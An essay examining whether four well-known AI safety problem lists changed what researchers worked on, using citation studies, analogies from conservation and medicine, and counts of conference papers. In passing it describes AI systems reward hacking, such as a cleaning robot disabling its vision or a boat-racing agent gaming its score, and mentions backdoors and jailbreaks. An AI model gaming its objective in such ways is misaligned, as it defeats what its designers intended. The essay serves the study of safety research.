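# Did AI Safety's Best-Known Problem Lists Change What Researchers Worked On?

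## Which problem lists are these, and what were they meant to do?

AI safety researchers try to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing harm, whether by accident, through misuse or by pursuing goals that nobody intended. A few papers in the field are problem lists, which describe unsolved problems for other researchers to work on. The four best known appeared in June 2016, September 2021, April 2024 and January 2025. The first two cover machine learning as a whole. The 2024 list covers only large language models, the systems behind chatbots, and the 2025 list covers only one branch of research on how neural networks work inside.

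All four lists were meant to guide research. It is harder to tell whether they changed anyone's research, partly because of how they were written.

### The five problems of 2016

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) set out five problems in about 21 pages of text. Of its six authors, Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Dan Mané worked at Google Brain, then Google's deep-learning research group; John Schulman was at OpenAI, Jacob Steinhardt at Stanford and Paul Christiano at UC Berkeley. Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit, had written an earlier agenda of this kind in 2014, on the theory of highly capable agents. In 2015 the Future of Life Institute, another non-profit, published an open letter that about 8,600 people signed, and attached a document of research priorities by Stuart Russell and colleagues.

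Amodei and colleagues wanted a set of problems that a machine learning researcher could test on existing systems. Public discussion of AI accidents at the time focused on superintelligent machines with badly chosen goals. Amodei and colleagues thought the case could be made without such scenarios, and that arguing from them could lead to imprecise speculation. Their stated goal was to identify problems "ready for experimentation today" and to review what others had written on them. Olah (2016) gave the same purpose in *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*, the announcement on Google's research blog, which aimed to ground the worries in real machine learning research.

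"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" is about accidents, meaning cases where a designer had a task in mind and the system built for it did something harmful and unexpected. It does not cover privacy, fairness, security or deliberate misuse. The paper sorts accidents by where the design went wrong. The designer may have written down the wrong objective function, which is the formula that scores a system's behaviour and that training pushes the system to maximise. The objective may be right but impractical to evaluate often. Or the objective may be right, but the system behaves badly because it learned from too little data or the wrong data. The paper uses a fictional office-cleaning robot as its example throughout.

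Two of the problems come from a wrong objective:

- **Side effects** are changes an AI system makes to its surroundings that its objective neither asks for nor forbids. The robot knocks over a vase because that is the quickest way across the room. Its designer could add a penalty for broken vases, but an office holds far too many breakable things to list.
- **Reward hacking** is scoring well on the stated objective without doing what the designer intended. A robot that earns reward for seeing no mess can switch off its own vision, and one that earns reward for each mess it cleans can make more of them.

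One comes from an objective that is too costly to evaluate:

- **Scalable oversight** means supervising an AI system on tasks whose results are too costly or too hard for people to check each time. The robot should throw away a stray sweet wrapper and put aside a stray phone. Asking the staff whether they have lost anything is a good check, but nobody can ask them after every decision.

Two arise during learning, even when the objective is right:

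- **Safe exploration** is learning by trial and error without taking dangerous actions along the way. The robot may try out different ways of mopping. It must not try putting a wet mop into an electrical socket.
- **Distributional shift** is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it meets in use. Cleaning methods that suit a factory floor could ruin an office, and a robot that has never seen a pet might wash one with soap. The authors worried most about systems that fail in this way while remaining confident.

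The paper does not name the problems consistently. The abstract uses "scalable supervision" where the body uses "scalable oversight", and the section on distributional shift is headed "Robustness to Distributional Change". These differences matter when counting papers by searching for a phrase.

Each problem comes with proposed experiments. The one for side effects puts an agent in a toy world where it must move a block past vases, arranged differently each time, to test whether it learns to spare them without being told to. The one for scalable oversight uses a simple control task, such as balancing a pole, in which the agent sees its reward on a random 10% of attempts. The one for distributional shift is to train a speech recogniser on one standard dataset so that its stated confidence stays accurate on noisy or accented speech. These are the most specific requests in the paper, so a later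 researcher who ran one of them would be better evidence of influence than one who only mentioned the topic.

### The three later lists

Dan Hendrycks, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues published *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* in 2021, with about 13 pages of main text. They called it a roadmap and presented it as a revised and expanded collection of problems, written with five years of hindsight. They also said that some of its themes extended those of 2016. Two of the four authors, Schulman and Steinhardt, had co-written the 2016 list. Schulman was still at OpenAI, and Steinhardt was by then at UC Berkeley, as was Hendrycks. Carlini was at Google.

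"Unsolved Problems in ML Safety" has four headings, which contain 14 smaller problems if each pair of "motivation" and "directions" passages counts as one. Robustness concerns systems that must withstand rare events and deliberate attack. One of its problems is adversarial robustness, or resistance to inputs designed to make a model fail, and the paper calls for research beyond attacks that alter an input only slightly. Monitoring concerns spotting hazards in a system, such as backdoors. For example, an attacker might tamper with a face-recognition lock so that it opens for anyone wearing a particular piece of jewellery. Alignment concerns giving systems objectives that match human values. It includes proxy gaming, which is close to what the 2016 list called reward hacking. The example is a boat-racing program that got a high score by going the wrong way, catching fire and ramming other boats.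 Systemic safety, the heading with the least precedent in the 2016 list, covers dangers in the setting around a system, and includes using machine learning to detect intruders in computer networks and repair insecure code.

*Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (Anwar, Saparov and colleagues, 2024) is far longer than the 2016 list, at about 100 pages before the references. *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* published the reviewed version in September 2024. Most of the paper's 42 authors were at universities, including the first, Usman Anwar, and the last, David Krueger, who were both at the University of Cambridge. None listed a leading commercial developer of language models as an employer, whereas four of the six authors in 2016 had worked at Google or OpenAI.

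The paper names 18 challenges in three groups:

| Group | Challenges | An example |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific understanding of language models | 7 | How a model picks up a new task from examples in its prompt |
| Development and deployment methods | 6 | Jailbreaks, prompts that get round a model's safety training |
| Sociotechnical challenges | 5 | Whose values a model should reflect |

The abstract mentions more than 200 research questions, and the paper numbers them up to 214. The last 34 are all about one challenge, the governance of language models, although the paper describes its focus as mainly technical and classifies 13 of its 18 challenges as fully technical.

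Anwar and colleagues were also the most explicit about whom they hoped to influence. They described the work as a call to action, wrote it mainly for junior researchers and newcomers, and meant each question to be roughly the size of a dissertation. After the success of large language models, many academics had come to feel that important research required a company's resources. The paper was partly a rebuttal to that view, arguing that academics could still contribute to this field.

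*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) covers only research that explains a neural network's behaviour by finding the computations inside it. Of its 29 authors, six were at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, three at Anthropic and two at Google DeepMind. One of the Anthropic authors did the work before joining. The others came from universities and smaller research groups. Apollo Research compiled the authors' views on behalf of Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic funder, with a warning that the result does not necessarily match any one author's opinion.

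The paper has three main parts and no numbered questions. The first covers methods and foundations: how to break a network into parts, describe what each part does and check the description. The second covers applications, such as monitoring a system for signs of dangerous behaviour or predicting how it will act in new situations. The third covers what the authors called socio-technical problems, including how technical progress might become useful to policymakers.

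### Reviews and requests in the same pages

All four lists combine a survey of existing research with a call for more. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), Amodei and colleagues wrote that safe exploration and distributional shift already had a sizeable literature, and called safe exploration "arguably the most studied" of the five problems. Olah conceded on the day the paper was announced that the field had already thought "quite a bit" about most of them. Later readers took the paper partly as a survey. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) describes it as a taxonomy drawn from a body of 170 papers, a figure that seems to be the length of the bibliography, which also includes books and open letters.

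Hendrycks and colleagues called robustness a long-standing challenge and described their directions as research that could be "started or continued" in the next few years. For many of their suggestions, they cite earlier work that had already made a start, in several cases Hendrycks's own. The 2024 study *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* calls the paper a "complementary survey of the AI safety landscape".

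The 2024 list gives background and related work for every challenge before proposing any new direction, though its authors said they were not attempting a full survey of any area. Sharkey and colleagues still cited it among recent reviews of interpretability and related topics. They called their own paper a "forward-facing review", and their discussion of sparse dictionary learning fits that label. This technique tries to split a network's internal activity into many separate features, only a few of which are active at once. They reported a 2024 experiment in which researchers replaced some of the internal activity of OpenAI's GPT-4 with a reconstruction from 16 million such features. The altered model predicted text only about as well as one trained with a tenth of the computing power. Sharkey and colleagues then suggested that the field might need a better way to train these dictionaries,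 or a different method altogether, but noted that researchers had already put a lot of effort into the question in recent years.

One can count uptake, meaning research on a listed problem after the list appeared, at least roughly. It is harder to establish steering, the part of uptake that would not have happened, or would have happened later, without the list. Suppose a researcher publishes a paper on safe exploration in 2018 and cites the 2016 list. She may have chosen the topic because she read about it there. She may equally have been working on it since 2014 and wanted a respectable reference for her first paragraph. Or she may have used the list's vocabulary to describe a project already under way. The published paper could look much the same in all three cases.

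The lists' influence is also hard to measure because they favoured problems on which people could make progress soon. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) chose problems that were ready for experimentation, "Unsolved Problems in ML Safety" (2021) chose ones "ready for research", and Anwar and colleagues prioritised challenges that were "prime for research". Such problems will probably attract work whether or not anyone lists them. The better a list was at identifying them, the more work on them we should expect even if nobody had read it, which makes it hard to tell from the literature whether the list prompted the research or only predicted it. Anwar and colleagues allowed for something similar with solutions, noting that some of their challenges might be solved as a by-product of efforts to make language models perform better.

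The lists also overlap. Reward hacking, or something very near it, appears in both the 2016 and 2021 lists. Interpretability is one of the 18 challenges in the 2024 list, with eleven sub-challenges, several of which return in the 2025 list. Stephen Casper of MIT co-wrote both of these later papers. Because of this overlap, even when a study plainly took its problem from a list, readers may not be able to tell which one.

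The difficulty is smaller for some problems than for others. Amodei and colleagues wrote that side effects and reward hacking, and to a lesser extent scalable oversight, had less prior work behind them, and that they aimed to define these problems more clearly and suggest preliminary lines of attack. They credited Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford, with an informal discussion of side effects in 2012, but there was still much less earlier work for later papers to continue. A jump in papers on side effects after June 2016 would therefore be better evidence that the list steered researchers than an equal jump in papers on safe exploration.

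## How can one tell whether a list changed what researchers worked on?

If papers on side effects became much more common after June 2016, the 2016 list may have persuaded people to take up the problem. It may also have sped up or named work that was already under way, or come out just as interest in the subject was growing quickly for other reasons. These possibilities leave different evidence in the literature.

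### Starting, speeding up, naming and recording

A list starts work on a problem if the researchers who take up the problem would otherwise have left it alone. One can check this by looking at when the first papers appeared. If nobody had published on the problem before the list, and several groups did so a year or two later, the list may well have started the work. A very short gap suggests otherwise, because a machine learning project usually takes months. A paper that comes out three weeks after a list was almost certainly under way already, unless its authors had seen a draft of the list.

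More often, some work predates the list, and the question is whether it grew faster afterwards. To find out, one has to count papers for several years before and after the list's publication. The growth beforehand is the prior trend, and only growth above that trend could be due to the list. Suppose a problem attracted 10 papers in one year, 20 in the next and 40 in the one after that. If 80 papers then appear in the year after the list, the earlier doubling has continued. If 120 appear, 40 of them are above the trend and need explaining. Even then, three years are a poor basis for a forecast, and counts for a small topic vary a lot from year to year.

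A list can also give a problem a name without changing what anyone does about it. Before 2016, researchers who wanted systems to learn by trial and error within safety limits often called their subject constrained or risk-sensitive reinforcement learning. If "safe exploration" caught on after 2016 while those older phrases became rarer, a search for the new phrase would show an increase that came partly from researchers using the list's vocabulary for work already under way. Detecting this requires reading the papers' methods as well as their abstracts and comparing them with the same researchers' earlier work. A common name is still useful because it helps researchers find one another's papers. It could even lead to faster growth some years later, which would make it hard to separate naming a problem from speeding up work on it.

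Finally, a list may only record what a field is already doing. After it comes out, the same people go on using the same methods and vocabulary, and the number of papers grows at the old rate. The list may still be cited often because it is convenient to cite. Starting work and speeding it up count as steering, but naming and recording it do not, at least not directly.

### When one event prompts both the list and the work

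Faster growth after a list appears is not conclusive either, because the same events may have prompted both the growth and the list. For example, the 2024 list included jailbreaks among its challenges. Companies had released chatbots with safety training, users soon found ways round it, and researchers began to study how. These events explain why jailbreaks were on the list, and they would have led to papers on jailbreaks in late 2024 even without the list Anwar and colleagues published that April.

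One way to tell is to compare a listed problem with a similar one that was not on the list. If the number of papers on each problem triples, something other than the list probably drove the growth. A fair match is hard to find, because the lists favoured problems that were ready for research. The unlisted problems may have been less promising to begin with, in which case the comparison would overstate the list's effect.

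McMahan and McFarland faced this difficulty in *Creative Destruction* (2021), which studied what happens to a research area after someone reviews it. They assembled 5.9 million journal articles from 1990 to 2016 and counted everything in the Annual Reviews journals, whose editors invite experts to survey a field, as a review. For each review, they looked at how often later papers cited its references together. In the seven years after a review, those references tended to be less divided into separate clusters than in the seven years before, and a few works that bridged the clusters became central.

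Reviewers often write about areas that are young and already changing, so McMahan and McFarland paired about 6,500 reviews with articles from other journals whose reference lists had a similar structure, to see whether those areas changed in the same way. Reviews were associated with a fall in clustering of 0.208 standard deviations when compared with a broad sample of articles, but only 0.070 when compared with the matched articles. The two samples differ in other ways too, but most of the apparent effect on clustering seems to have come from the kind of area that attracts reviews. Matching made much less difference to a second effect, on how closely the works were linked overall, which fell from 0.145 to 0.109. A similar correction could shrink the apparent effect of a problem list by a little or a lot, and one cannot know which without trying it.

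### What a citation can tell us

Citations of the list are the easiest thing to count, but they vary in how much influence they show. A passing citation supports a general remark, such as "safety matters", and could be removed without changing the paper. A substantive citation comes from a paper that takes its problem, definition or test from the list. Telling them apart requires reading the citing papers, and a well-known list has too many to read in full, so one has to take a sample.

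In a hypothetical example, 1,000 papers cite a list. A researcher reads a random sample of 100 and finds that 12 cite it substantively. The 95% confidence interval for the true share is about 7% to 20%, or 70 to 200 of the 1,000 papers. Five of the 12 are by the list's own authors or continue projects that began before the list appeared. Excluding them leaves seven, with an interval of about 3% to 14%, or 30 to 140 papers.

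The list may not have steered even those seven, since their authors might have taken up the problem anyway. The sample could also miss some of the list's influence. Suppose one paper builds a test that the list proposed, and twenty later papers use the test and cite only the paper that built it. None of the twenty will be among the 1,000, and neither will a paper by someone who heard about the problem in a talk and never opened the list.

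*How status of research papers affects the way they are read* (Teplitskiy, Duede and colleagues, 2022) reports a survey of researchers about works they had cited. In 2018 the team emailed 63,049 researchers who had published papers in 2015 and asked each about two works in their paper's reference list. They received answers from 9,380 researchers about 17,154 citations, across 15 fields. The main question was how much each work had influenced the research choices in the paper, on a five-point scale.

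In 54% of cases the reported influence was minor or very minor, which might mean that the cited work had led to an extra sentence or two in the discussion. In 17.6% it was major or very major, meaning that the cited work had shaped a core part of the paper, such as the choice of theory or method, or had motivated the whole project. The estimated chance of major influence rose with the number of citations, from 6.2% for a work with one citation to 15.6% for a work with 1,000 and 20.6% for a work with 10,000.

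So the invented 12% is not outlandish for a list with 1,000 citations. It should probably be somewhat lower than the survey's figure, since an author may feel that a paper shaped her work without having taken a problem, definition or test from it. It is also unclear how well the survey applies to AI safety, since only about 15% of the people emailed finished it and none of its 15 fields was computer science. People may also exaggerate how much famous work influenced them, though Teplitskiy and colleagues found little sign of this. Showing some respondents how often others had cited the work did not measurably change the influence they reported.

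They also pointed out a weakness in the usual method, where an outsider reads the paper and labels the citation. An author may owe a great deal to a work but barely say so in the text, and the outsider will then label the citation as minor. In *Read before you cite!*, Simkin and Roychowdhury reached a gloomier conclusion by studying misprints that people had copied from one another's reference lists. They estimated that only about 20% of those who cite a paper have read it. That estimate depends heavily on assumptions about how misprints spread, so I would give the survey more weight, but neither result supports treating a raw citation count as a measure of influence.

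Citations can also move from one work to another without anyone changing topic. All four problem lists double as reviews, and McMahan and McFarland found that reviews draw citations away from the works they discuss. By their main estimate, an article's first mention in a review reduced its expected citations by about 11% in every later year. Once they allowed for differences between articles, the median loss among reviewed articles was close to 40% for each review, though about 30% of reviewed articles gained citations. Typically, later authors cited the review instead of the articles in it. If problem lists work the same way, a paper on side effects might cite Amodei and colleagues where it would once have cited Armstrong's 2012 discussion.

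### The price of changing topic

Adding a citation takes an author almost no effort, whereas moving to a new topic can be expensive. In *The Elasticity of Science*, Myers (2020) estimated how expensive it is for medical researchers in the United States. He studied calls for proposals in which the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the country's main public funder of such research, set aside money for a fairly narrow subject, such as brain tumours in children. He measured how closely each call resembled each scientist's earlier publications and looked at who applied.

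Scientists responded to money, but much more to how similar a call's topic was to their existing work. *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), the American Economic Association's summary of the study, reports that being in the top percentile for similarity had roughly 100 times the effect of being at the 80th percentile. So most of the people who answered a call were already doing nearly the same work.

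Myers inferred from these decisions that scientists valued a project one standard deviation closer to their past work as much as a fourfold increase in expected grant funding. One standard deviation is not a large distance. For someone who has just tested a Zika vaccine in monkeys, the closer project might be a monkey trial of a dengue vaccine, and the more distant one a DNA vaccine against a monkey relative of HIV. Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), a blog post that quotes the abstract of an earlier draft, gives the equivalent funding as an extra $1 million a year.

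In *Scientist led or mission oriented*, Myers (2019) also compared scientists whose proposals were equally good but whose chances of winning funding differed because of unrelated limits on NIH budgets. Those who won published more, and their papers were closer to the subject of the call, but both effects faded after four to five years. He estimated that a 30% change of direction cost roughly $4 million, while a typical call had only $2–3 million to share among its winners.

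A problem list comes with no money, so one would expect it to move established researchers even less. But AI safety may be easier to enter than biomedicine. A biomedical laboratory often has single pieces of equipment that cost over $100,000, while someone who trains small neural networks can switch topics and keep the same computers. Students have no earlier topic to give up, and Anwar and colleagues hoped mainly to reach junior researchers and newcomers. The choice of topics also matters. NIH staff told Myers that they used these calls to fill gaps in their portfolio, whereas the lists favoured problems that were ready for work. A list will probably have the most success with researchers who are already close to one of its problems, but its effect on them is hard to measure because they are also the most likely to have taken up the problem without it.

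Besides needing money, researchers face a chicken-and-egg problem with new topics, which Clancy describes in *Steering Science with Prizes*. They need other people in the area to review and cite their work, so it is risky to be first. A widely recognised marker of a promising topic can help them move to it together. Clancy was discussing prizes and other honours, but a list by well-known authors might have the same effect at no cost. If it did, we should see several unconnected groups start on the same problem within a year or two of the list and then begin to cite one another.

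### Two fields that went back to their lists

Conservation scientists have done something close to the check that AI safety would need. In 2008 a workshop drew up 100 questions whose answers would most help conserve biodiversity, and the participants published them the following year. *Ten-year assessment of the 100 priority questions for global biodiversity conservation* (Jucker, Wintle and colleagues, 2018) examined what had happened to those questions since.

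By July 2016, 229 papers had cited the list. Of these, 104 cited it in passing to support a general statement about the importance of conserving biodiversity, and 70 cited it to justify research on one of its topics. Another 32 compiled priority lists of their own, and five suggested topics that the list should have included. The 70 papers, or 31%, are an upper limit on substantive citations, because a researcher may find the list after starting a project and still cite it to justify the work.

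Jucker and colleagues also asked which questions had attracted work. For each question they searched for review articles published since 2009, reasoning that a topic with reviews has enough research behind it to summarise. They judged 6,934 reviews by title and abstract, and estimated an average of 53 relevant ones per question. A group of 222 people rated how relevant the questions were to conservation. Twenty-one questions were gaps, with above-median relevance but below-median research effort. Many of them concerned freshwater ecosystems, how social structures shape people's dealings with nature, or the effects of conservation measures.

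A funder could use those 21 questions, but they are weak evidence of whether the list changed what researchers worked on. Half the questions must fall below the median for effort, however much attention the list received. If relevance and effort had been unrelated, about 25 questions would have come out as gaps, which is close to the actual 21. The count also began in 2009, so there is no earlier trend to compare it with.

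Questions that people rated as more relevant tended to have more reviews, with a correlation of 0.29, but people also gave higher ratings to topics they knew well. Jucker and colleagues could not tell whether researchers work hardest on the most pressing problems or whether problems seem pressing once they have been studied a lot. A survey that asked AI safety researchers which listed problems matter most would leave the same doubt.

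In medicine, a British initiative called the James Lind Alliance brings together patients, carers and clinicians in partnerships, each of which agrees on a list of the most important unanswered questions about treating a condition. The first 14 partnerships covered conditions from asthma to stroke. *Patients’, clinicians’ and the research communities’ priorities for treatment research* (Crowe, Fenton and colleagues, 2015) compared the treatments in these partnerships' lists with the treatments in 1,682 registered studies, mostly clinical trials, that recruited patients in the UK.

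| Type of treatment | Patients' and clinicians' priorities | Non-commercial trials | Commercial trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drugs, vaccines and biologicals | 18% | 37% | 86% |
| Surgery, radiotherapy, devices and diagnostics | 23% | 31% | 11% |
| Education, psychological and physical therapies, and other treatments | 59% | 32% | 3% |

The mismatch is large, but it does not show that researchers ignored the lists, because many of the trials came first. The trials were registered between 2003 and 2012, and the partnerships finished their lists between 2007 and 2013. Crowe and colleagues said that one could not expect the priorities to show up in research done at the same time. They measured how far the lists departed from existing practice. It helps to know this before looking for uptake, because a list of problems that researchers are already working on will seem successful even if it has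 no effect. One could compare *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* with the papers of 2019 and 2020 in the same way.

*Assessing the extent to which current clinical research is consistent with patient priorities* (2015) reports a similar gap for people on or near dialysis. Only about 20% of clinical research addressed their top ten priorities, and four of the ten received virtually no attention. An average over a whole list can hide such differences, so it is better to count the research on each problem separately.

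The most persuasive evidence in Crowe and colleagues concerns a single trial. The asthma partnership had included breathing exercises among its priorities. Stephen Holgate, who chaired a national body for respiratory research, said the subject would never have emerged with so much enthusiastic support if the alliance had not brought patients and researchers together. Crowe and colleagues report that, as a result, a funder paid for a randomised trial of breathing exercises. This is only one case, and they are the only source for the link between the list and the trial, but unlike the percentages, it bears on whether the list steered research.

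### What AI safety could borrow

Sorting citing papers by why they cite a list would work as well for AI safety as it did for conservation. It would be more informative if it also recorded whether each citing paper shares an author with the list and whether its authors had published on the problem before. Counting the work on each problem is also feasible if the count starts several years before the list. The 2016 and 2021 lists are old enough for this, but the 2025 list is less than two years old, so researchers have had little time to read it, finish a project and publish. The numbered questions in the 2024 list would suit a count like the one in conservation. The 2025 list has no numbered questions, so two people counting its uptake might well disagree about what to count.

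The medical method depends on trial registers, which record studies that are still recruiting, including some that never lead to a paper. AI safety has no such registers, and outsiders mostly see finished papers. They cannot see abandoned projects or work that companies keep private, and they often cannot tell whether a project began before or after a list came out.

Finding a comparison group is harder still. Myers could compare scientists who won a grant with similar ones who did not, and McMahan and McFarland had thousands of reviews to match. AI safety has only four well-known lists, and anyone could read each of them for free from the day it appeared, so there is no group of otherwise similar researchers known to have missed them. Statistics can therefore show that work on a problem grew faster than its prior trend, or than work on a similar problem, but not whether the list caused the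 growth.

To tell whether a list changed what researchers worked on, one has to look at individual projects. The best candidates would be papers that report an experiment proposed in a list, written by people who had not worked on the problem before and who credited the list with the idea. One could also ask authors directly, as Teplitskiy and colleagues did. An author who says that a list changed her plans may be misremembering or being polite, so it would be worth checking her answer against what she published before the list came out.

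## Was AI safety research already growing when the lists appeared?

Safety research was growing when each of the four lists came out, though the evidence for 2016 is thinner than for later years.

### Around 2016

In *AI safety*, Juric, Sandic and Brcic (2020) searched three academic databases for papers published between 1985 and 2019 in 11 areas, from explainability to reward hacking. They adjusted their search terms until about 90% of the results they sampled were relevant, and found a marked increase in research since 2015. The 2016 list came out in June, so it is unlikely to have started the rise. Even if 2016 was the first busy year, researchers must have submitted many of that year's papers before June.

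Interpretability, including work on making AI decisions explainable, contributed most to the growth, and research on adversarial examples also grew strongly. Reward hacking, safe exploration and distributional shift had far fewer papers, and Juric and colleagues described all three as emerging. They did not search for papers on side effects. The rise that began in 2015 therefore came mostly from topics outside the list's five problems, so it is a poor baseline for judging those five.

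The search terms also left out relevant work. A paper counted under distributional shift only if it contained the exact phrase "distributional shift", the phrase "artificial intelligence", and either "generalization" or "safety". The search could easily miss a paper that called the same problem "domain adaptation". Similarly, the search for safe exploration missed work that used only the older names for the subject.

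Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, used a smaller sample but read the papers in full. They searched two databases up to 1 November 2023, added papers by following citations from 11 influential works, and kept 383 of the 2,783 candidates. Publications grew increasingly fast from 2016, and they assumed that the spread of deep learning, the training of large neural networks, was part of the reason. They did not test that explanation, but it is reasonable, and deep learning could also have prompted the 2016 list.

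Their yearly counts start in 2015, which leaves only one year before the list. They also followed citations from 11 works, one of which was *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* itself, so their sample probably contains more papers connected with the list than a neutral one would. But only 117 of the candidates came from following citations, so this bias is unlikely to explain the growth.

### Three conferences since 2019

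For the later lists, the most useful time series comes from a 2026 study that classified all 55,794 papers accepted since 2019 at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, three leading machine learning conferences. A language model sorted the papers by title and abstract into four classes: AI safety; truthfulness, reliability and explainability; ethics and fairness; and general capabilities. It classified 2,328 papers (4.2%) as AI safety and assigned each of these to one of 17 subdomains, such as interpretability or scalable oversight.

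| Year | Accepted papers | Safety papers | Share | Safety papers as a multiple of the year before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 2,701 | 9 | 0.3% | – |
| 2020 | 3,669 | 26 | 0.7% | 2.9 |
| 2021 | 4,674 | 31 | 0.7% | 1.2 |
| 2022 | 4,998 | 48 | 1.0% | 1.5 |
| 2023 | 6,619 | 101 | 1.5% | 2.1 |
| 2024 | 8,905 | 370 | 4.2% | 3.7 |
| 2025 | 12,249 | 744 | 6.1% | 2.0 |
| 2026 (no NeurIPS yet) | 11,979 | 999 | 8.3% | 1.3 |

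The last multiple is too low because it compares two conferences with three. *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (Khanbayov and Kurban, 2026) counted 7,105 papers accepted at ICLR and ICML in 2025. If 6.1% of those were about safety, the number of safety papers at the two conferences more than doubled, from about 430 in 2025 to 999 in 2026.

The early counts are too small to support strong conclusions. The near-tripling from 2019 to 2020 amounts to 17 papers, and a few mistakes by the language model could change it a lot. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* came out in September 2021. The number of safety papers grew by an average factor of 1.86 a year from 2019 to 2021 and 1.80 from 2021 to 2023. Taken at face value, these rates suggest that the list made no difference to the pace, but that result depends on the small 2019 count. If that count had been 12 instead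 of 9, the earlier factor would have been 1.61, and growth would seem to have sped up after the list. As a share of accepted papers, safety did grow slightly faster after 2021, by a factor of 1.52 a year compared with 1.41 before. None of these differences is large enough to mean much.

### The jump in 2024

The largest recent jump came between 2023 and 2024, when the number of safety papers rose from 101 to 370. The conferences accepted a third more papers overall in 2024 than in 2023, and the share about safety rose by a factor of 2.7.

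OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022. Submissions usually close around the end of September of the previous year for ICLR, around the end of January for ICML and in May for NeurIPS. So researchers submitted their ICLR 2023 papers before ChatGPT came out, and had only about two months with it before the ICML 2023 deadline. The 2024 conferences were the first for which everyone had time to start and finish a project after its release.

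Papers on language models in general increased just as abruptly. Khanbayov and Kurban counted them at five conferences, the same three plus one on language and one on computer vision. They found fewer than 340 a year up to 2022, then 944 in 2023 and 3,720 in 2025, while papers on reinforcement learning grew steadily over the period. Khanbayov and Kurban did not try to establish causes, and the timing alone does not prove that chatbots drove the growth in safety research. But chatbots probably had a lot to do with it.

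*Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* appeared in April 2024, in the middle of this jump. Someone who tested its effect by extending the trend from 2021 to 2023 would predict about 180 safety papers for 2024 and 330 for 2025. The actual numbers were roughly twice as high in both years, so the list would seem to have had an enormous effect.

The deadlines rule most of that out for 2024. ICLR and ICML had closed to submissions before April, and they accepted 55% of that year's papers at the three conferences, by Khanbayov and Kurban's counts. If the 370 safety papers were spread across the conferences in the same proportion, about 200 were submitted before the list came out. Even if safety papers' share had been twice as high at NeurIPS as at the other two, ICLR and ICML together would have had about 140, more than all three conferences had in 2023.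 The NeurIPS deadline came about a month after the list, which left very little time to take up a new problem and write a paper on it.

The 2025 conferences are a fairer test because even the earliest deadline fell several months after the list appeared. The number of safety papers doubled that year, but it had grown faster the year before. The totals therefore give no sign that the list sped up safety research as a whole. The list could still have moved researchers between safety topics, which the totals would not show.

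*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* came out in late January 2025, days before the ICML deadline, so it could hardly have affected papers at that year's ICLR or ICML. Authors submitting to NeurIPS that year had less than four months to use it. The 2026 conferences are the first whose authors could all have read the list well before submitting.

### A much broader count

The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), part of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, reports far larger numbers. Its latest figures show 11,829 AI safety articles with American authors from 2019 to 2024, or 21% of the world total, which implies about 56,000 articles worldwide. There were 585 in the conference classification over the same six years.

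The results differ partly because ETO draws on English-language articles in a database of more than 280 million scholarly works, according to ETO's *Documentation*, while the conference classification covers only three selective conferences. ETO also defines safety research broadly, as work on making AI systems do what they are meant to do in real conditions with minimal adverse side effects. This includes explainability, bias and robustness to noisy data, whereas the conference classification puts explainability and fairness in separate classes. ETO trained its classifier on labels from simple rules, such as keyword matches, and warns that the classifier sometimes includes irrelevant articles. ETO's definition excludes research agendas, so the problem lists would probably not count as safety research.

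This count is broad, but it is better evidence than the conference series for the years around the 2021 list because it includes far more articles. ETO's *The state of global AI safety research* reports about 30,000 articles from 2017 to 2022. Annual output grew 315%, or about a third each year, and almost all of that growth came before ChatGPT. AI research as a whole more than doubled over the same years, according to ETO's *The state of global AI research*, so safety research grew faster than the field. The next edition, ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket*, covers 2018 to 2023 and reports growth of 312%, with an especially large increase in 2023.

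Growth rates within one of these editions are safer to use than comparisons between them. The first edition attributes about 12,000 of its 30,000 articles, or 40%, to American authors. The latest attributes slightly fewer, even though it covers two more recent years of a growing field. ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* mentions more accurate records of authors' affiliations, which may explain the drop.

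### What the papers were about

Adversarial robustness was the largest subdomain in the conference data from 2020 to 2022, and interpretability overtook it in 2023. Over the whole period, interpretability had 657 papers, alignment training had 457, adversarial robustness had 298, and red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) had 286. About 91% of all safety papers date from 2024 or later, so these totals mostly describe recent work.

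The 2021 list opened with robustness when adversarial robustness was already the largest area. Interpretability became the largest area a year before the 2024 list included it among its 18 challenges, and two years before the 2025 list. Neither of these later lists could have caused its rise, though the 2025 list may have influenced what interpretability researchers did next.

The classification is less useful for studying the 2016 list. Of that list's five problems, only scalable oversight has its own subdomain, with 164 papers. A paper on distributional shift could be in the reliability class, which doesn't count as safety research, and a paper on side effects could be under any of several headings.

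Some of the growth may also come from researchers relabeling old work as AI safety, which the language model could not detect from titles and abstracts. The count is also limited to papers accepted at conferences, and much safety research appears only as preprints, workshop papers or blog posts. Control, the study of how to use an AI system safely even if it is trying to cause harm, accounts for just nine of the 2,328 papers.

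### Who wrote them

A second part of the conference study searched each safety paper's first page and acknowledgements for the names of known safety organisations, training programmes and funders. A language model then checked whether each match was a real connection or only a mention. In 2019, five of the nine safety papers had such a connection. In 2026, 150 of the 954 safety papers with available text had one, or 16%. The search missed an estimated 10% of affiliations, but including them would raise the 2026 figure only to about 17%.

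Most of the growth came from people without a known tie to the safety organisations or their funders. Papers by people with such ties rose from five to 150, while papers by outsiders rose from four to about 800. Many of these outsiders may be the kind of academic that Anwar and colleagues hoped to recruit with the 2024 list, but the spread of chatbots could have drawn them in without it.

The falling share also doesn't show that the lists failed to spread beyond their authors' circles, because the conference study recorded who wrote and funded the papers, not what the papers' authors had read. Researchers outside the safety organisations are less likely to have learned a list's ideas by talking to its authors, so if a list did influence them, their citations are one of the few places where that influence might show.

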